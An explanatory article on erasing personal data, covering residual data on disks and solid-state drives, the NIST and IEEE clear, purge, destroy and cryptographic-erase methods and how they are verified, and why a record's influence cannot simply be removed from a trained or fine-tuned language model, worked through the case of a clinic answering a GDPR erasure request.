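# Erasing Personal Data from Storage Media and from Trained AI Models

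## What it means to erase data from a disk and from a model

Data erasure means making recorded information unrecoverable. Erasing disks, tapes and phones is an old engineering problem, and organisations that sell, reuse or scrap their equipment can follow published standards for it. Privacy law has since given individuals a right to demand erasure, and some of the data they want erased has gone into training AI models. An organisation that trains a model on personal records ends up with both the records and a large set of numbers that the records helped to shape. Engineers know how to erase the records, but it is much less clear whether anyone can erase their effect on the numbers, or how an outsider would check.

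### What deletion leaves on a disk

A computer's file system stores the contents of files in one place and an index of their names and locations in another. Deleting a file usually changes only the index. The system removes the file's entry and marks its space as free, but the contents remain until another file overwrites them. In *SoK* (2013), a survey of secure deletion, Reardon, Basin and Capkun trace this to a design assumption that people delete files to free up storage space. Most users wrongly assume that the contents are gone. The data left on the medium is called residual data.

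Data left on a drive after deletion takes little skill to find. According to Abertay University's *Researchers recover 75,000 'deleted' files from pre-owned USB drives* (2020), researchers there bought 100 used USB drives through an online auction site. Although 98 looked empty, the sellers had properly wiped only 32. With publicly available tools, the team recovered every file from 42 drives and partial files from another 26, including tax returns and bank statements.

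Solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory chips, add a second source of residual data. Flash cannot overwrite a page of data in place; the drive has to erase a whole block of pages first. So when a program saves a new version of a file, the drive's controller writes it somewhere else and redirects the old address to the new location. The earlier version stays in the chips, but the computer no longer has an address for it. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), wrote 1,000 small files to such a drive, took it apart and read the chips directly. They found up to 16 stale copies of some files. The counts come from drives of that period, but the stale copies result from the way flash works. The drives they tested also held between 6 and 25% more physical storage than advertised, which leaves room for old copies. Their chip reader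 cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one could cost as little as $200.

### Irrecoverable to whom

If someone overwrites a file on one of these drives, a buyer who plugs the drive into a laptop will find only the new contents, but one who removes the chips and spends $200 on a reader may find the old contents. Whether the file is gone therefore depends on how the buyer reads the drive.

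The standard definition includes this dependence. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current guideline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to target data on the medium "infeasible for a given level of effort". Target data is the particular information to be erased. The level of effort is the skill, tools, time and access that a person trying to recover it is assumed to have. The dictionary of SNIA, a storage industry association, has nearly the same wording and credits it to ISO/IEC 27040, an international standard on storage security.

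In a July 2025 draft of the NIST guideline, Chandramouli and Hibbard described a wide range of effort to recover data, from someone at a keyboard with no special tools or knowledge to a party such as a nation state with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. The guideline's three methods, clear, purge and destroy, protect against different levels of effort.

Besides equipment, Reardon and colleagues sort adversaries by when they get access, how often, and whether they can compel the owner to give up a password. Encryption protects the files on a lost laptop from a thief, but not from a court that can order the owner to produce the passphrase. If an adversary copied the disk last month, nothing done to the disk today will erase that copy.

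This framework does not support calling erased data "irrecoverable" without qualification. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes sanitisation as treatment that reduces the likelihood of retrieval, and its *Secure sanitisation and disposal of storage media* opens with a warning that the guidance will not protect data from "a skilled, well-funded laboratory". A stronger promise would have to cover recovery techniques that nobody has invented yet. An erasure claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level of recovery effort.

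The storage standards also assume that the target data is somewhere on a device, even if it may be hard to reach. When an operator cannot single it out, the NIST draft allows the operation to be widened to all user data on the device. Reardon and colleagues make the assumption explicit. They deal with data that the owner can address by a handle, such as a file name or a database record, and set aside the problem of finding and deleting "all derivative works of data". A trained model is a derivative of its training records in this sense.

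### How training spreads a record's influence

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. The model makes a prediction from one record, and the training program compares the prediction with the true answer to calculate the error. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for each record and usually goes through the whole collection more than once.

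A model with two weights can show what happens to a single record during training. Suppose a program fits the straight line y = a + bx to five records, each a pair (x, y): (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 10). Both weights start at zero, and the program trains first on (5, 10). The line predicts 0, so the error is 10. With a step size of 0.01, the program adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to a and, because b is multiplied by x, 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5 to b. For the next record, (1, 2), the line predicts 0.6, so the error is 1.4 and each weight rises by 0.014. If the program had skipped (5, 10), the line would have predicted 0, the error would have been 2, and each weight would have risen by 0.02. The first record therefore changed both weights directly and also changed the size of the second record's correction, and it slightly affects every later correction too.

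If the steps are small enough, many passes bring the weights very close to the line with the smallest total squared error, which for these five records is

y = 0.2 + 1.6x.

Now delete (5, 10) and fit the line again to the remaining four:

y = 2.0 + 0.7x.

Both parameters have changed a lot, but neither of the old ones, 0.2 and 1.6, stored the record's values, 5 and 10. Setting either old parameter to zero would ruin the line's fit to the other four points and still leave the fifth point's influence in the other parameter.

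Subtracting the record's share does not work either. The slope of 1.6 is a weighted sum of the five y-values, in which (5, 10) accounts for 2.0 and the other four together for −0.4. Taking away the 2.0 leaves a slope of −0.4, but the correct slope without that record is 0.7. The subtraction fails because the weights depend on which points are in the set. This hardly matters with two parameters and five points, since anyone can refit the line in a minute, but a large model may take weeks to train.

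Records also differ in how much they affect the fitted model. The point (3, 5) lies exactly on the first line, and a refit without it gives y = 0.2 + 1.6x again, because the other four points already implied that line. The point (5, 10) did not fit the pattern of the others, so removing it changed both the slope and the intercept.

### What a language model keeps

A language model is trained in the same way on text. Given a stretch of writing, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the error is large when it gave the actual next token a low probability. It has billions of weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes.

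Few organisations can afford training on that scale. Many instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specialised collection of their own. Fine-tuning adjusts the published weights by the same kind of small correction, so the influence of the new records mixes with that of the earlier training data.

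Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe the contents of the finished weights as statistical relationships learned from the training data, unlike the records in a database. In places those relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce a particular training passage verbatim or nearly so. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call getting the passage out extraction. Lemley and Cooper stress that memorisation is a technical term, not a comparison to a student memorising for an exam.

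Most training text is not memorised in this sense, partly because models don't have room for it. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits of such record-specific information per parameter. They measured this by training small models, of up to about 7 million parameters, on random data. If the figure also holds for a model of 8 billion parameters, over a thousand times larger, that model can hold at most about 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of those 7 terabytes. The rest of what the model learns is general patterns, like the line that four points imply without the fifth. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports a test on a large Portuguese collection. When models were given the first half of a training document, their output matched six or fewer consecutive words of the second half in over 99% of cases.

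Such averages are of little use for predicting what a model will memorise from a small fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning often repeats the same documents, which makes memorisation more likely. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that no model could have seen before. After repeated passes, the models completed these documents word for word, while their success on similar invented documents outside the training set stayed near zero. Limited capacity doesn't prevent this memorisation, because a few tens of thousands of short documents take up far less than 3.6 gigabytes.

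### A clinic, 50,000 letters and one request

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), establishes a right to erasure. A person can require whoever controls their personal data to erase it without undue delay on any of six grounds, for example if the data is no longer necessary for its purpose or the person has withdrawn the consent its use was based on. The right does not apply to the extent that using the data is necessary for certain other purposes, such as complying with a legal obligation, protecting public health or defending a legal claim.

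Suppose a clinic has fine-tuned an open-weight language model on 50,000 patient letters to help its doctors draft new ones. Four of the letters concern one patient, who now asks the clinic to erase them everywhere, including whatever the model has kept of them. Assume that the clinic no longer has any legal duty to keep the letters and that no other exception applies, so it must at least erase the stored copies.

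| Place | What is there |
|---|---|
| Patient database | The four letters, filed under the patient's name |
| Solid-state drive | The physical storage beneath the database and the training file, with possible stale copies of the letters in its chips |
| Backups | Earlier copies of the database |
| Training file | The text of all 50,000 letters, including the four |
| Checkpoints | Snapshots of the model's weights, saved during fine-tuning |
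| Deployed model | The final weights, which the doctors use |

Security officers are used to dealing with the first four places, though the work is tedious. Backups are easy to forget, so the UK Ministry of Justice's *Data Destruction* guidance extends erasure to backup, archive and disaster-recovery systems, with confirmation "to a degree of relative confidence". The letters exist as text in each of these places, so the clinic can search for them or at least knows which device they are on.

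The clinic cannot search the checkpoints or the deployed model for one person's data, because the weights carry the combined effect of 50,000 letters on top of the developer's original training. Deleting the training file does not change those weights. *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 slide presentation by Jensen published by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes two ways to answer an erasure request. The organisation can remove the person from the training data and retrain from scratch, which Jensen thinks is unlikely to happen for large language models, or it can train the existing model further to remove the information, which has sometimes proved ineffective. Retraining would be easier for the clinic than for the developer of a large model, since the clinic could go back to the published weights and repeat only its own fine-tuning. It is disputed whether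 the law requires the clinic to do anything about the model.

Like nearly all such requests, the patient's also leaves open the level of effort the erasure must withstand. She may be worried about a receptionist who types her name into the deployed model and reads the output, the equivalent of the buyer with a laptop. Or she may be worried about someone who obtains a copy of the weights and can analyse them or train them further. A remedy that protects her against the receptionist could fail completely against someone with the weights.

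## Erasing the stored copies by clear, purge or destroy

The clinic can erase the patient's four letters from its storage media by following NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, a guideline by Chandramouli and Hibbard that replaced a 2014 version in September 2025. It offers three methods. Clearing a medium protects against someone who tries to recover the data through its normal interface. Purging also protects against recovery in a laboratory and may leave the medium reusable. Destroying gives the same protection as purging but makes the medium unusable.

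### Choosing a method

To choose between clear, purge and destroy, an organisation first rates the harm that disclosing the data would do as low, moderate or high. It then considers whether anyone will use the medium again and who will control it. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard count a drive as still under the owner's control when it goes out for repair under a contract that protects confidentiality, but not when the owner exchanges it under warranty and never gets it back.

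A flowchart in the final guideline turns these answers into a method. Connolly, in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide from the erasure-software company Blancco, describes its outcomes, which come to roughly this:

| Harm from disclosure | Medium stays in the organisation | Medium leaves the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear or, preferably, purge | Purge |
| Moderate | Purge | Purge |
| High | Purge | Destroy |

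If nobody is going to reuse the medium, the draft suggests that destroying it may be the simplest and cheapest course.

The flowchart leaves room for judgement. Under the draft, the owner of moderately sensitive data may choose clearing if they accept that someone with enough time, knowledge and skill could still retrieve some of it. Chandramouli and Hibbard want owners to weigh the consequences of disclosure, the cost of recovering the data, the cost of sanitising it and how long it will stay sensitive. The cost of recovery matters because an adversary may put more effort into more valuable information, as a SNIA white paper points out. But in the final text, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend purging over clearing whenever possible.

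Once the owner has chosen a method, the technique for carrying it out depends on the type of medium. The new guideline no longer lists techniques device by device, as the 2014 one did. Except for cryptographic erase, Chandramouli and Hibbard refer readers to IEEE 2883, to specifications from the US National Security Agency, or to another standard that the organisation has approved. SNIA (2022) summarises IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, as a set of techniques specific to each medium and each interface. Storage hardware changes quickly, and NIST took eleven years to revise its guideline.

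The standards used to be weak on how to choose between the methods. Another presentation from SNIA (2022) listed the standard that covered each step of sanitisation, but had only question marks beside the step that depended on the sensitivity of the data. IEEE 2883.1-2025 now gives guidance on that choice. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, describes it as a companion to IEEE 2883, where readers can look up what data each method may leave behind.

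The international standard ISO/IEC 27040:2024 treats sanitisation as part of data governance. An organisation needs a disposal policy, criteria for choosing a method, and records of what it did. Many organisations seek certification under a related security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, and *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) reports that auditors now check storage explicitly.

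The UK guidance, from NCSC, is meant to stop ordinary users with commercial recovery tools and people who hire a forensic service. NCSC considers this proportionate for OFFICIAL data, the lowest UK government classification. A forensic service may open the drive, so this attacker is stronger than the one that clearing protects against, but weaker than the laboratory that purging has to withstand. A British and an American organisation could therefore mean different things when they call a drive sanitised.

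### Overwriting and the 35 passes

Clearing usually means overwriting every address the computer can reach with new values, such as zeros. Some devices, including basic phones and some office equipment, offer no way to do this, and a factory reset may be the only option. The reset may delete only the pointers to the files and leave their contents in memory, where someone who reads the chip directly might find everything. Under Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft, this still counts as clearing, provided that the interface available to the user doesn't make it easier to retrieve the data.

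For years, cautious organisations overwrote their magnetic disks many times. A write head does not follow exactly the same path on every pass, so they worried that a sliver of the old magnetisation might survive at the edge of the track, where a sensitive enough microscope could detect it. Gutmann (1996), in *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*, proposed a sequence of 35 passes. No single drive needed all 35, but the sequence covered all the main ways in which drives then encoded data, so users could apply it without knowing which one their drive used.

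The US Department of Defense had its own overwriting patterns in manual DoD 5220.22-M. According to *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88* (Schriver, 2025), a consensus formed around three passes, and the Department retired its standard in 2006.

Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar (2008), in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data*, put the worry to the test with a magnetic force microscope. On a used drive of a then modern type, they could recover a single overwritten bit correctly about 56% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%. One character of text takes eight bits, so the chance of getting a whole character right is

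0.56⁸ ≈ 0.0097,

or about 1%. For a surname of ten characters, the chance is below one in 10²⁰. These odds also assume that the investigator already knows exactly where on the disk to look.

In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the past practice of using up to 39 passes because it achieves very little protection. In the softer final wording, as Connolly reports it, clearing does not require multiple passes on some media, and anyone who wants more assurance should purge or destroy instead. Both versions reflect the fact that a second pass goes to the same addresses as the first, so it is of little use against data that has no address.

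### Data that overwriting misses

Such places on a drive include defective areas that the drive has taken out of use, spare capacity and unallocated space (NIST, 2015). Solid-state drives have a lot of spare capacity because the controller needs free blocks to move data around and spread the wear.

Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft has an example with numbers. A drive contains 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the computer can address 900 GB. The remainder is

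1,024 − 900 = 124 GB, or about 12% of the drive.

User data can end up anywhere in the drive's full 1,024 GB, so a program that overwrites every address once may leave as much as 124 GB of old contents. If each of the clinic's 50,000 patient letters takes up 4 kilobytes as plain text, they total 200 megabytes, and the space the program can't reach could hold about 620 copies of all of them.

Wei and colleagues, who had found the stale copies of files in flash chips, also measured how well overwriting removes data. They filled drives with recognisable patterns, applied an erasure technique, and then read the chips directly to see what remained. Programs that overwrite a single file, a technique developed for magnetic disks, performed worst. They left between 4 and 75% of a file's contents on the solid-state drives tested.

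Overwriting the entire drive worked better. Two passes were usually enough, because the second pass makes the controller reuse most of the spare blocks. On one drive, however, about 1% of the data, roughly a gigabyte, survived twenty passes. These drives were from around 2010, so the percentages may not hold for current drives, but users still cannot direct a write to a particular block.

### Purging with the drive's own commands

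Since the computer cannot reach the spare area, the drive has to do the erasing itself. Manufacturers build sanitise commands into the drive's controller for this purpose. A command can overwrite the medium from inside the drive, or it can perform a block erase, which resets the flash blocks, including those with no address. It can also perform a cryptographic erase, which removes the encryption key but leaves the data in place.

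SNIA (2023) gives the steps for erasing a drive. The operator makes sure that no application is still writing to the drive, takes it offline, and issues the erase command, which is called Sanitize on drives with the common NVMe interface. If the command fails, the operator tries again. After it succeeds, the operator checks the result. If the command or the check fails permanently, the drive may have to be destroyed.

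In IEEE 2883, purging means that nobody can recover user data from the medium, "even if the device is disassembled and the media read at a low level" (SNIA, 2024). It must therefore withstand a nation-state laboratory, the most capable attacker in the NIST draft's range. This is a much stronger guarantee than clearing provides, but it depends heavily on the manufacturer because the drive's owner cannot see what the purge command does.

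Some manufacturers have implemented erase commands incorrectly. Wei and colleagues tested twelve solid-state drives, eight of which reported supporting a built-in erase command for the older ATA interface. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not check whether the command had worked. Of the other seven, only four carried out the command reliably. One drive reported success but left all its data intact, and the researchers could still open its file system.

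IEEE 2883 reflects this experience. Schriver notes that this ATA command, Secure Erase, now carries a warning against relying on it without the manufacturer's confirmation. On a solid-state drive, it qualifies only as clearing. A newer ATA command, Sanitize, can qualify as purging. Because the names are similar, a clinic should ask its contractor which command the erasure software uses.

Degaussing is another technique for magnetic media. A machine applies a strong magnetic field, which wipes out the pattern that represents the data. The field has to be strong enough for the particular medium. Newer magnetic disks resist demagnetisation more than older ones, so an old degausser may fail on them. Degaussing is unlikely to erase flash memory, which stores data as electric charge, but it can still break a device's electronics. A drive that no longer works after degaussing has not necessarily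 been erased. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that some media may stop working with the target data still on them.

Under the final guideline, degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique", even though it leaves modern hard disks unusable. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues listed as open questions whether degaussing is a purge or a destruction technique, how clear and purge differ, and whether resistance to advanced laboratory techniques should remain the threshold for purging. IEEE is working on a separate standard for purging and destruction, and on another for cloud storage.

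### Cryptographic erase

A self-encrypting drive always encrypts everything it stores, and the user cannot switch the encryption off. This lets the drive erase its contents without overwriting them. In a typical design, the process has four steps.

1. The drive generates a random data key and uses it to encrypt each piece of data before storing it. The encrypted form is called ciphertext.
2. The drive encrypts the data key with another key, called the wrapping key, and stores the data key only in this wrapped form. The wrapping key may depend on the user's password.
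3. When an authorised user reads a file, the drive unwraps the data key and decrypts the file.
4. On receiving an erase command, the drive overwrites the data key or the wrapping key with zeros, ones or random values.

Erasing the wrapping key is enough if no other copy of the data key exists, because nobody can then unwrap it. The ciphertext stays on the drive, but it is unreadable without the data key. Erasing the key usually takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the drive. It also makes stale copies and spare blocks unreadable, provided that they too hold only ciphertext under the same key. It may be the only workable way to purge storage rented from a cloud provider, because the customer cannot reach the physical drives.

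Cryptographic erase can be used only if all the sensitive data was encrypted before it reached the medium. If a clinic used a drive for a year and then turned on encryption, unencrypted letters from that year may remain in blocks that the computer cannot address, and erasing the key does not affect them. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft rules out cryptographic erase in that situation, and also when nobody knows whether sensitive data was stored before encryption was turned on.

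The owner must also be able to erase every copy of the key. A recovery key in a safe or with an outside service would make the ciphertext readable again. Encryption software makes this harder because it often keeps keys in ordinary files, which can leave stale copies. The draft allows such software to be used on a lost phone, where a fast remote wipe is valuable, but recommends adding another method unless the organisation is confident that it has destroyed every copy of the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard say the final guideline clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

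A drive may retain data even when its owner follows the erase procedure correctly. The draft includes a sample of the statement that a manufacturer should publish, written for an imaginary "Acme" hard drive. This drive leaves its device logs unencrypted and keeps them after the erase. If it finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location and continues, then reports success if everything else worked. A buyer who saw only the success message would not know that part of a key might have survived.

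In *Self-Encrypting Deception*, Meijer and van Gastel (2019) reverse-engineered the firmware of several solid-state drives from Crucial and Samsung. On some models, the data key did not depend on the user's password. The firmware only compared the password with a stored value, and the researchers could bypass that check and read the data. Discarding the password on such a drive therefore does not make the data unreadable. The Samsung 840 EVO had a different problem. It stored its key information in an area where each new version is written to a new location, the same behaviour that leaves old copies of a patient's letter on flash storage. An old, unprotected copy of the data key could therefore remain after the user set a password.

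If the implementation is sound, recovering the data is as hard as breaking the encryption. The draft measures that difficulty by the strength of the key or the encryption algorithm, whichever is lower. The final guideline requires a strength of at least 128 bits, according to BitRaser. A machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try all 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key.

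That figure holds only as long as nobody finds a shortcut. An attacker who has copied the ciphertext can keep it and wait for one, which is not possible with data that a block erase has removed. In the final guideline, Chandramouli and Hibbard added a caution that future advances, including quantum computers, could make cryptographic erase insufficient for data that stays sensitive for a long time, such as a medical history, which can stay sensitive for the rest of the patient's life.

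Most self-encrypting drives use an encryption scheme called XTS-AES. Earlier versions of its standard put practically no limit on how much data a drive could encrypt with one key, although encrypting more data with the same key gives an attacker more to analyze. The 2025 revision recommends at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and sets a hard limit of 256 tebibytes. Chandramouli and colleagues say this change may affect most self-encrypting drives. A 4-terabyte drive with a single key would exceed the recommended amount.

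### Destroying the medium

Destruction must withstand the same laboratory recovery techniques as purging, and it also makes the medium unusable. It is the remaining option for a drive that no longer responds to commands, and the flowchart prescribes it for highly sensitive data on a medium that leaves the organisation. Customers cannot use it for rented cloud storage because they have no device to destroy.

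The technique most people think of is shredding, and IEEE 2883 does not approve it. SNIA gives the reason: a fragment of a disk platter only 2 millimetres square can hold large amounts of recoverable data. Current hard drives store roughly a terabit per square inch or more. At one terabit, a fragment of that size holds

4 mm² ÷ 645 mm² × 10¹² bits ≈ 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 775 megabytes. The text of all 50,000 patient letters would fit on it more than three times over. Reading the fragment would take laboratory equipment, but a laboratory is exactly what destruction is supposed to withstand. Pulverising has fallen out of favour for the same reason, and the final NIST guideline, as Connolly reports, advises against both techniques for anything above the lowest level of sensitivity.

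IEEE 2883 still approves melting and incineration. Improvised methods are unreliable. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft notes that bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

Destruction also has drawbacks that make many organisations reluctant to use it. Melting and burning can take more energy than shredding, and a destroyed drive cannot be resold or reused. These drawbacks are a reason to purge a drive where purging works, but a poor reason to clear it and sell it, since the buyer then gets any data the overwriting missed.

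### The clinic's drive, backups and training file

The clinic is not a US agency, but it can use the same scale. It could reasonably rate the letters as highly sensitive, because they contain medical details about identifiable people and will remain sensitive for decades. The solid-state drive will stay in the clinic, so the flowchart leads to purging.

The usual sanitise commands erase the whole drive, which also holds the records of every other patient. Overwriting just the four letters would run into the problem that Wei and colleagues measured, and erasing part of a drive is hard to verify. It is cleaner to move everything the clinic wants to keep off the drive and then purge it completely.

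The clinic should copy files to the new drive one by one, because an exact image of the old drive would include its free space and any deleted letters there. Database software can also keep deleted entries inside its own files for a while, so it is safer to export the remaining records and load them into a fresh database than to copy the database file. The clinic removes the four letters from the training file in the same way, by writing a new file of 49,996 letters to the new drive. If it also moves the checkpoints and the deployed model, it copies their weights unchanged, along with anything they retain of the patient's letters.

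The new drive should encrypt everything from the first write. If it can use different keys for different portions of the data, the clinic may be able to meet a later deletion request by erasing one key.

How the clinic purges the old drive depends on the drive's history. If the drive has encrypted its contents since it was new and no key has ever left it, a cryptographic erase quickly makes the old database, the old training file and all their stale copies unreadable. A block erase afterward takes little extra effort and removes the ciphertext too, which protects the letters if someone later finds a weakness in the cipher. If someone turned on encryption later, or nobody remembers when it was turned on, the clinic should rely on the block erase. If the drive does not respond to the command, the clinic should have it melted or incinerated.

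The same drive would need different treatment if the clinic wanted to sell it. For highly sensitive data on a medium that leaves the organisation, the flowchart prescribes destruction, even though purging already protects against data recovery in a laboratory. The clinic can still purge the drive before handing it to a disposal company. A presentation at the storage conference FMS (2025) recommends sanitising devices before they leave the owner's control, even for transport, so that a lost drive does not expose its data.

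The clinic can degauss backups on magnetic tape with a machine that matches the tape. For backups on rented cloud storage, it has to erase the encryption key, which works only if the backup was encrypted before it was uploaded and nobody has kept another copy of the key. If the backups are on a second solid-state drive, the clinic can treat that drive like the first.

An old backup contains everyone's records, so the clinic has to make a new backup from the cleaned database before it erases the old one. It then has to find and erase every earlier backup that includes the letters. If one remains, restoring the database from it after a failure could put all four letters back.

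## Checking and certifying that stored data is gone

After a drive reports that it has erased itself, someone still has to decide whether the data is gone. In NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard split this decision into two parts. Verification checks whether the sanitisation operation completed. Validation determines whether the operation effectively sanitised the target data, given how sensitive the data is.

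### Verification and validation

To verify a clear or a purge, the operator checks the tool's reported status, looks for errors and anomalies, and checks the health of the medium. *Is the Data Really Gone?* (Hands, Geldman and Hatfield) demonstrates this on a solid-state drive, whose log first lists a block erase as 61% complete and later as "Completed Successfully". After degaussing, the operator checks that the machine finished its cycle, and after destruction, someone inspects the remains.

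The person who validates the result then considers what could have gone wrong anyway. The July 2025 draft of the NIST guideline gives these grounds for doubt:

- Part of the medium no longer responds, although the device seems to work.
- The technique does not suit the medium or the sensitivity of the data. Degaussing a solid-state drive is the draft's example.
- Unqualified people did the work, or their equipment was unapproved or badly calibrated.
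- The outcome falls short of a minimum requirement. A shredder might cut an optical disc into pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows.
- The scope was too narrow, as when someone overwrites a drive with ordinary write commands and misses its spare capacity.

In the shredder example, the machine ran normally to the end, so verification would succeed and validation would fail. An organisation that rejects a result either repeats the method with a different technique or escalates to a stronger method. For instance, if the block erase on the clinic's drive failed, the clinic could try the drive's own sanitise overwrite or, if it doesn't have one, have the drive incinerated. Before any second attempt, the operator has to check again whether the medium is reusable, because the first attempt may have broken it.

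Not all engineers use the two words this way. Hands and colleagues use "validation" to mean testing whether a manufacturer has implemented the erase command correctly, and "verification" to mean the practical checks that a drive's owner can do. A buyer who reads that a drive has "validated" erasure should find out which meaning the seller intends.

### How much of the medium to read

The obvious check is to read the drive and look for old data. Under the NIST draft, elaborate sampling of the contents after a clear or purge is unnecessary unless the organisation explicitly requires it. According to BitRaser, the final guideline keeps that position. The change from the 2014 version was deliberate, since the draft's change log records that almost all the earlier language on verification was removed.

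IEEE 2883 has more detailed rules. Suhler (2023), who chairs the group that wrote the standard, explains in *The IEEE Security in Storage Working Group* that the group wrote it partly because some existing documents had no mandatory requirements, which made claims of compliance with them meaningless. The standard distinguishes full verification, in which the operator reads every area to be checked and compares it with the expected value, from representative sampling. Hands and colleagues, writing while the standard was still a draft, describe sampling as reading random locations that are spread across the whole addressable space and add up to at least 5% of it. They prescribe sampling after a clear and full verification after a purge, in both cases only "if data verification is required". Hatfield (2022), who edited the standard, says in *IEEE Std 2883 Standard for Sanitizing Storage* that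 full verification is typically recommended after either method, though sampling may be adequate.

In principle, an organisation can follow both NIST and IEEE 2883, using NIST's rules to decide whether to read the medium and IEEE 2883 to decide how much of it to read. Their defaults differ, and how much that matters depends on the kind of failure.

Suppose an erase failed in such a way that only the patient's four letters survived, in four separate places that the computer can address. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including any one of them, so the chance of missing all four is

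0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

Sampling is unlikely to find four letters left on a drive. But a failed purge is more likely to leave a large part of the drive untouched, and almost any sample would reveal that. One of the drives that Wei and colleagues tested reported success but kept all its data. Reading a few megabytes would have stopped an operator from passing that drive based on its reported status.

Reading a single drive is also quick, taking half an hour for 900 gigabytes at 500 megabytes per second. The clinic has one drive full of medical letters, so it has good reason to require the full read that NIST leaves optional. A data centre retiring thousands of drives might reasonably choose sampling instead.

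### What reading the drive cannot show

Even a full read covers only the addresses that the computer can access. On the drive in NIST's example, it would miss the 124 gigabytes of spare capacity. A full read can therefore test whether data has been cleared, meaning that no one can recover it through the drive's normal interface, but it cannot confirm the stronger protection of a purge.

Modern erase commands make reading harder still, because block erase and cryptographic erase can both invalidate the error-correcting codes that a drive stores with its data. Reads then fail until someone writes new data. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2023) lists two workarounds. Some drives return made-up data without accessing the medium, and others rewrite the medium to make it readable, which is slow. *Sanitization* (Suhler, 2025) notes that by August 2025 drives with the NVMe interface had a way to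 read the medium without reporting these errors, but verification still could not check deallocated media, which is space the drive has marked as unused. Many drives deallocate everything at the end of a sanitise operation to avoid an extra round of writing to the flash.

Cryptographic erase is the hardest method to check, because it leaves the ciphertext in place and the operator has no particular value to expect when reading the drive. The operator can only confirm that the drive no longer returns the old contents, for example by writing a known pattern before the erase and looking for it afterwards. But the pattern will disappear whether the drive has destroyed its old key or has switched to a new one and left a copy of the old key in its flash, where a laboratory might find it.

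Logue (2024), a conference presentation with several verification case studies, reports two cases in which reading the code revealed faults. A review of one manufacturer's solid-state drive firmware found that the drive was not erasing all copies of its keys. A review of a new sanitisation product found numerous sections of code that did not meet the purge requirements of IEEE 2883, and the manufacturer fixed them all.

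Hands and colleagues think that proof of a correct implementation has to come from third parties who can review the design and take sacrificial devices apart. An ordinary owner cannot do this, and so relies on their work and on the manufacturer's account of it. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft advises buyers to ask vendors which areas each sanitise command misses, how long it takes and what any validation testing found. A buyer can act on the answers more easily before buying the drive than after storing personal data on it. US federal agencies must also use encryption modules validated under a government standard, FIPS 140.

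The owner has to trust other parties besides the manufacturer. Suhler lists four customer worries: a bug in the drive's firmware, an attacker who has tampered with the firmware, a bug in the software that issues the command, and a technician who used the software incorrectly. Customers who cannot settle these doubts may destroy the drive. According to Hatfield, tens of millions of drives are destroyed every year, and users demand destruction even when complete and verifiable wiping is possible.

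A certification scheme could replace some of this trust with independent testing. In 2023 the IEEE group was exploring one, though Suhler wondered whether manufacturers would pay for it. In January 2026 Chandramouli and colleagues still listed among open questions what counts as "proof" of sanitisation.

### Erasing part of a shared drive

Partial sanitisation means erasing some of the data on a medium and keeping the rest. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise sanitising the whole device whenever possible.

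Erasing one customer's partition may leave some of that customer's data on the device. For example, when the controller replaces a worn-out block, the old block may keep its contents outside the partition. The operator can then read the erased partition and find it empty without learning anything about that block. Sanitise commands typically work on the entire device, so the operator usually has to erase a single partition with ordinary write commands, which cannot reach such blocks.

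A data centre operator can't wipe a whole drive when one customer leaves if the drive still holds other customers' data. The NIST draft accepts partial sanitisation here if the drive stays in the operator's physical possession, customers can reach it only through interface commands, and the operator trusts the partial mechanism on that particular drive. Under those conditions the next customer can read only what the drive offers through its interface, but this no longer holds once the drive leaves the operator's possession. Chandramouli and Hibbard add that partial sanitisation is worth considering when the alternative is no sanitisation.

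Separate encryption keys make partial erasure much more practical. If a drive encrypts each partition under its own key and can erase the keys individually, destroying one key makes all of that partition's blocks unreadable, including worn-out ones, wherever they are. Suhler describes the same approach for a single file about one person. A separate key-management appliance keeps the keys and supplies them to the drive, which holds them only temporarily. If the customer is ordered to forget that person, the operator deletes every copy of the file's key from the appliance.

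The clinic could set up its new drive this way, with a key for each letter. A 256-bit key takes 32 bytes, so the keys for 50,000 letters would need

50,000 × 32 bytes = 1.6 megabytes.

Storing so many keys is easy, but proving that no copy of a deleted key remains is harder, and Suhler lists this as an unsolved complication. An appliance that holds valuable keys will have its own backups, and each backup contains the keys that the clinic later wants to delete.

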